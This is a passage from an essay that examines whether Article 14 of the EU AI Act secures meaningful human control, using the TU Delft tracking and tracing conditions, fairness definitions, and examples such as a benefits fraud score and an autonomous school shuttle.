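An overseer who must prevent unfair outcomes needs to know what counts as unfair. Corrêa and colleagues found that the Act mentions fairness only five times in 144 pages and never defines it in its binding part. Recital 27 describes it in terms such as equal access, gender equality and the absence of discriminatory impacts.

Individual fairness and group fairness are technical concepts that can conflict. Individual fairness means that people with the same attributes receive similar predictions, while group fairness means that different demographic groups receive proportionally similar outcomes.

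Suppose the fraud score covers 1,000 claims from people born in the country and 1,000 from migrants. It flags 100 claims in the first group and 200 in the second, because migrants in this city have changed address more often. Two people with the same history get the same score whatever their origin, so in this sense the system is fair to individuals. The caseworkers could make it fairer to groups by clearing 100 of the migrants' flags, but they would then treat people with identical histories differently because of where they were born.

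Article 14(2) directs oversight at risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, but does not specify which differences in results between groups an overseer should prevent. Discrimination law narrows the choice, and a court can decide whether a difference is justified, but a caseworker can't settle that question during her shift. If nobody senior has decided it, she will apply her own idea of fairness or, more probably, accept the one built into the software.

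Corrêa and colleagues also connect fairness with empathy, the ability to understand another person's circumstances. Their example is a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns of a disability or trouble at home, and offers extra time. The caseworker, who may not speak to claimants, has no opportunity for this kind of empathy. Corrêa and colleagues argue that the Act could at least have required that overseers have enough time.

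The objection about fairness applies to the Delft account too, since it also leaves open whose moral reasons count. That is reasonable in a philosophical definition, because a legislature can settle the question differently for cars and for benefits. It is less reasonable in the Act, because the question then falls to a software company or a junior official, who have less authority than a legislature to answer it for everyone.

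### Whether the conditions are a fair measure of law

A law may fail a philosophical test simply because the test was made for something else. The phrase "meaningful human control" has more than one meaning. *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, a summary by CASSIS at the University of Bonn of an article by Scott Robbins, lists several questions that the phrase leaves open, including which humans count, whether people must keep control over the things that are meaningful in life, whether each actor has the control it needs, and what a human controls, such as the training data, the inputs or the outputs.

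For the school shuttle, "meaningful human control" could mean the engineer's control over the training data, the town council's choice of route or the supervisor's stop button. Anyone who judged a law by the phrase alone could therefore reach almost any verdict. A defender of the Delft account can reply that the account picks one meaning and states it as two conditions, so the phrase's ambiguity does not affect the test. That is mostly right, although Veluwenkamp's point about motivating and normative reasons shows that some ambiguity remains in the account.

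Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, raises a more serious problem, which is that people who call for such control in the name of safety, dignity and responsibility commonly fail to state which purpose they have in mind. These purposes can favour different arrangements. An emergency brake that no human can delay may best serve safety. Dignity may require that a benefit claimant can speak to a person, even if that person makes more mistakes than the software. Responsibility requires somebody who can fairly answer for the result. Davidovic's later comment on weapons, *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (2025), argues that humans can exert control in various ways and that good policy needs a careful taxonomy of them.

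EU law also involves humans for different reasons. Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that requiring human review can imply that everything before the review may be automated, whereas the GDPR and the AI Act explicitly exclude certain kinds of automation. The purpose of oversight stated in Article 14 of the AI Act does not include responsibility. Corrêa and colleagues observe that it also omits human autonomy, which much of the literature treats as the point of oversight.

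TU Delft's *What is meaningful human control?* does state a purpose for control, which is to affect outcomes so that users, designers or developers "can take responsibility and act upon it". This answers Davidovic's complaint, but it also means that failing the tracing condition would show only that Article 14 fails to secure responsibility. Article 14 might still reduce risk very well.

How much this limit matters depends on whether the two purposes differ. Sterz and colleagues give reason to think that they often don't, because their definition of a person who can reduce risk requires moral responsibility and good intentions. In the shuttle example, the engineer did not feel responsible for its daily operation, and this was itself a risk to the children. The conditions are therefore a fair measure of the Act where they bear on preventing harm, and a less fair one where they only help to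 decide whom to blame afterwards.

### Must a statute state a condition to secure it?

Comparing a law's wording with a definition can make the law look weaker than it is, because laws often change what people know and care about without mentioning either. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, for example, does not require the nominated individual to feel answerable for safety information, but the threat of prosecution will probably make them feel that way.

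The AI Act's penalties could work in the same way, as Sterz and colleagues suggest for intentions. But a fine on the benefits office would affect the director far more than the caseworker, who has heard that the decision isn't hers. The fine might lead him to learn how the score works or to tell her that she is responsible, and either would help satisfy the tracing condition. He might equally buy a better record-keeping system. The Act therefore makes it more likely that there is a suitable person, but doesn't ensure it.

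Stating the condition would not be enough either. If Article 14 required overseers to be aware of their responsibility, many employers would ask them to sign a form saying that they were, which would be the empty procedure that Koulu feared. A critic who points out that a condition is missing from the text therefore also has to show that no other rule would bring it about in practice.

### Could a regulator check responsiveness to reasons?

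A regulator could check part of the tracking condition, although it looks hard to enforce because it concerns how a system would behave in circumstances that may never occur. If the law named ten circumstances that a fraud check must take into account, such as domestic violence or serious illness, the regulator could test a pair of claims for each, one with the circumstance and one without, and see which pairs received the same score.

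A caseworker might still correct the software, so the regulator would also have to test the caseworker and the software together. One caseworker would take 140 minutes to process the 20 claims, at seven minutes each. Testing every combination of the ten circumstances would require 1,024 claims, or about 119 hours, so the regulator would have to choose which combinations to test.

Such a test can show that a system ignores a particular reason, but it can't prove that the system responds to all the relevant ones, because an untested circumstance might matter just as much. Vehicle regulators accept a similar limit when they approve a car after a finite set of traffic scenarios. The limit therefore doesn't justify leaving tracking out of the law, since regulators can still test it in part.

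Defenders of the conditions admit that they need more work. TU Delft's 2022 AiTech paper on meaningful human control, published in *AI and Ethics*, calls translating the concept into design and engineering practice "far from trivial" and presents a set of properties for developers as a step towards it. Those properties may help a developer more than an inspector, who also needs a list of relevant reasons and a pass mark. Choosing these is partly a political decision that philosophers can't make for a legislature.

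### If awareness of responsibility stayed a matter of ethics

The second demand of tracing, that someone regard a decision as her own, seems the least suited to law because an inspector cannot see whether it is met. Leaving it to professional ethics would not deprive accident victims of compensation, since product liability does not depend on anyone's awareness.

Making overseers feel accountable also carries a risk. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability can make overseers more attentive, but can also discourage them from overriding a system if they must then file a report and fear that they can't justify themselves. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports a legal analysis by Fink, who worries that the overseer may become a "liability sponge" that absorbs responsibility for failures they cannot realistically prevent. Requiring overseers only to be aware of their responsibility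 would make both problems worse.

But without any legal support for this demand, people who know about a danger would have less reason to act on it, especially in organisations that divide the work so that each employee can assume somebody else is deciding. It would also be harder to blame anyone fairly afterwards. Professional ethics is weakest in these organisations because it depends on people seeing a decision as theirs.

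The 2018 definition offers a way to resolve the dispute, because whether an overseer is *in a position* to understand that she is answerable depends largely on what her employer tells and shows her. The law could therefore require employers to tell overseers which decisions are theirs and how those decisions turned out. An inspector could check whether employers had done this without assessing how overseers feel. An overseer would also need the facts and the power to decide differently, or she would become a scapegoat. Whether she then took the responsibility seriously would still be a matter of ethics.
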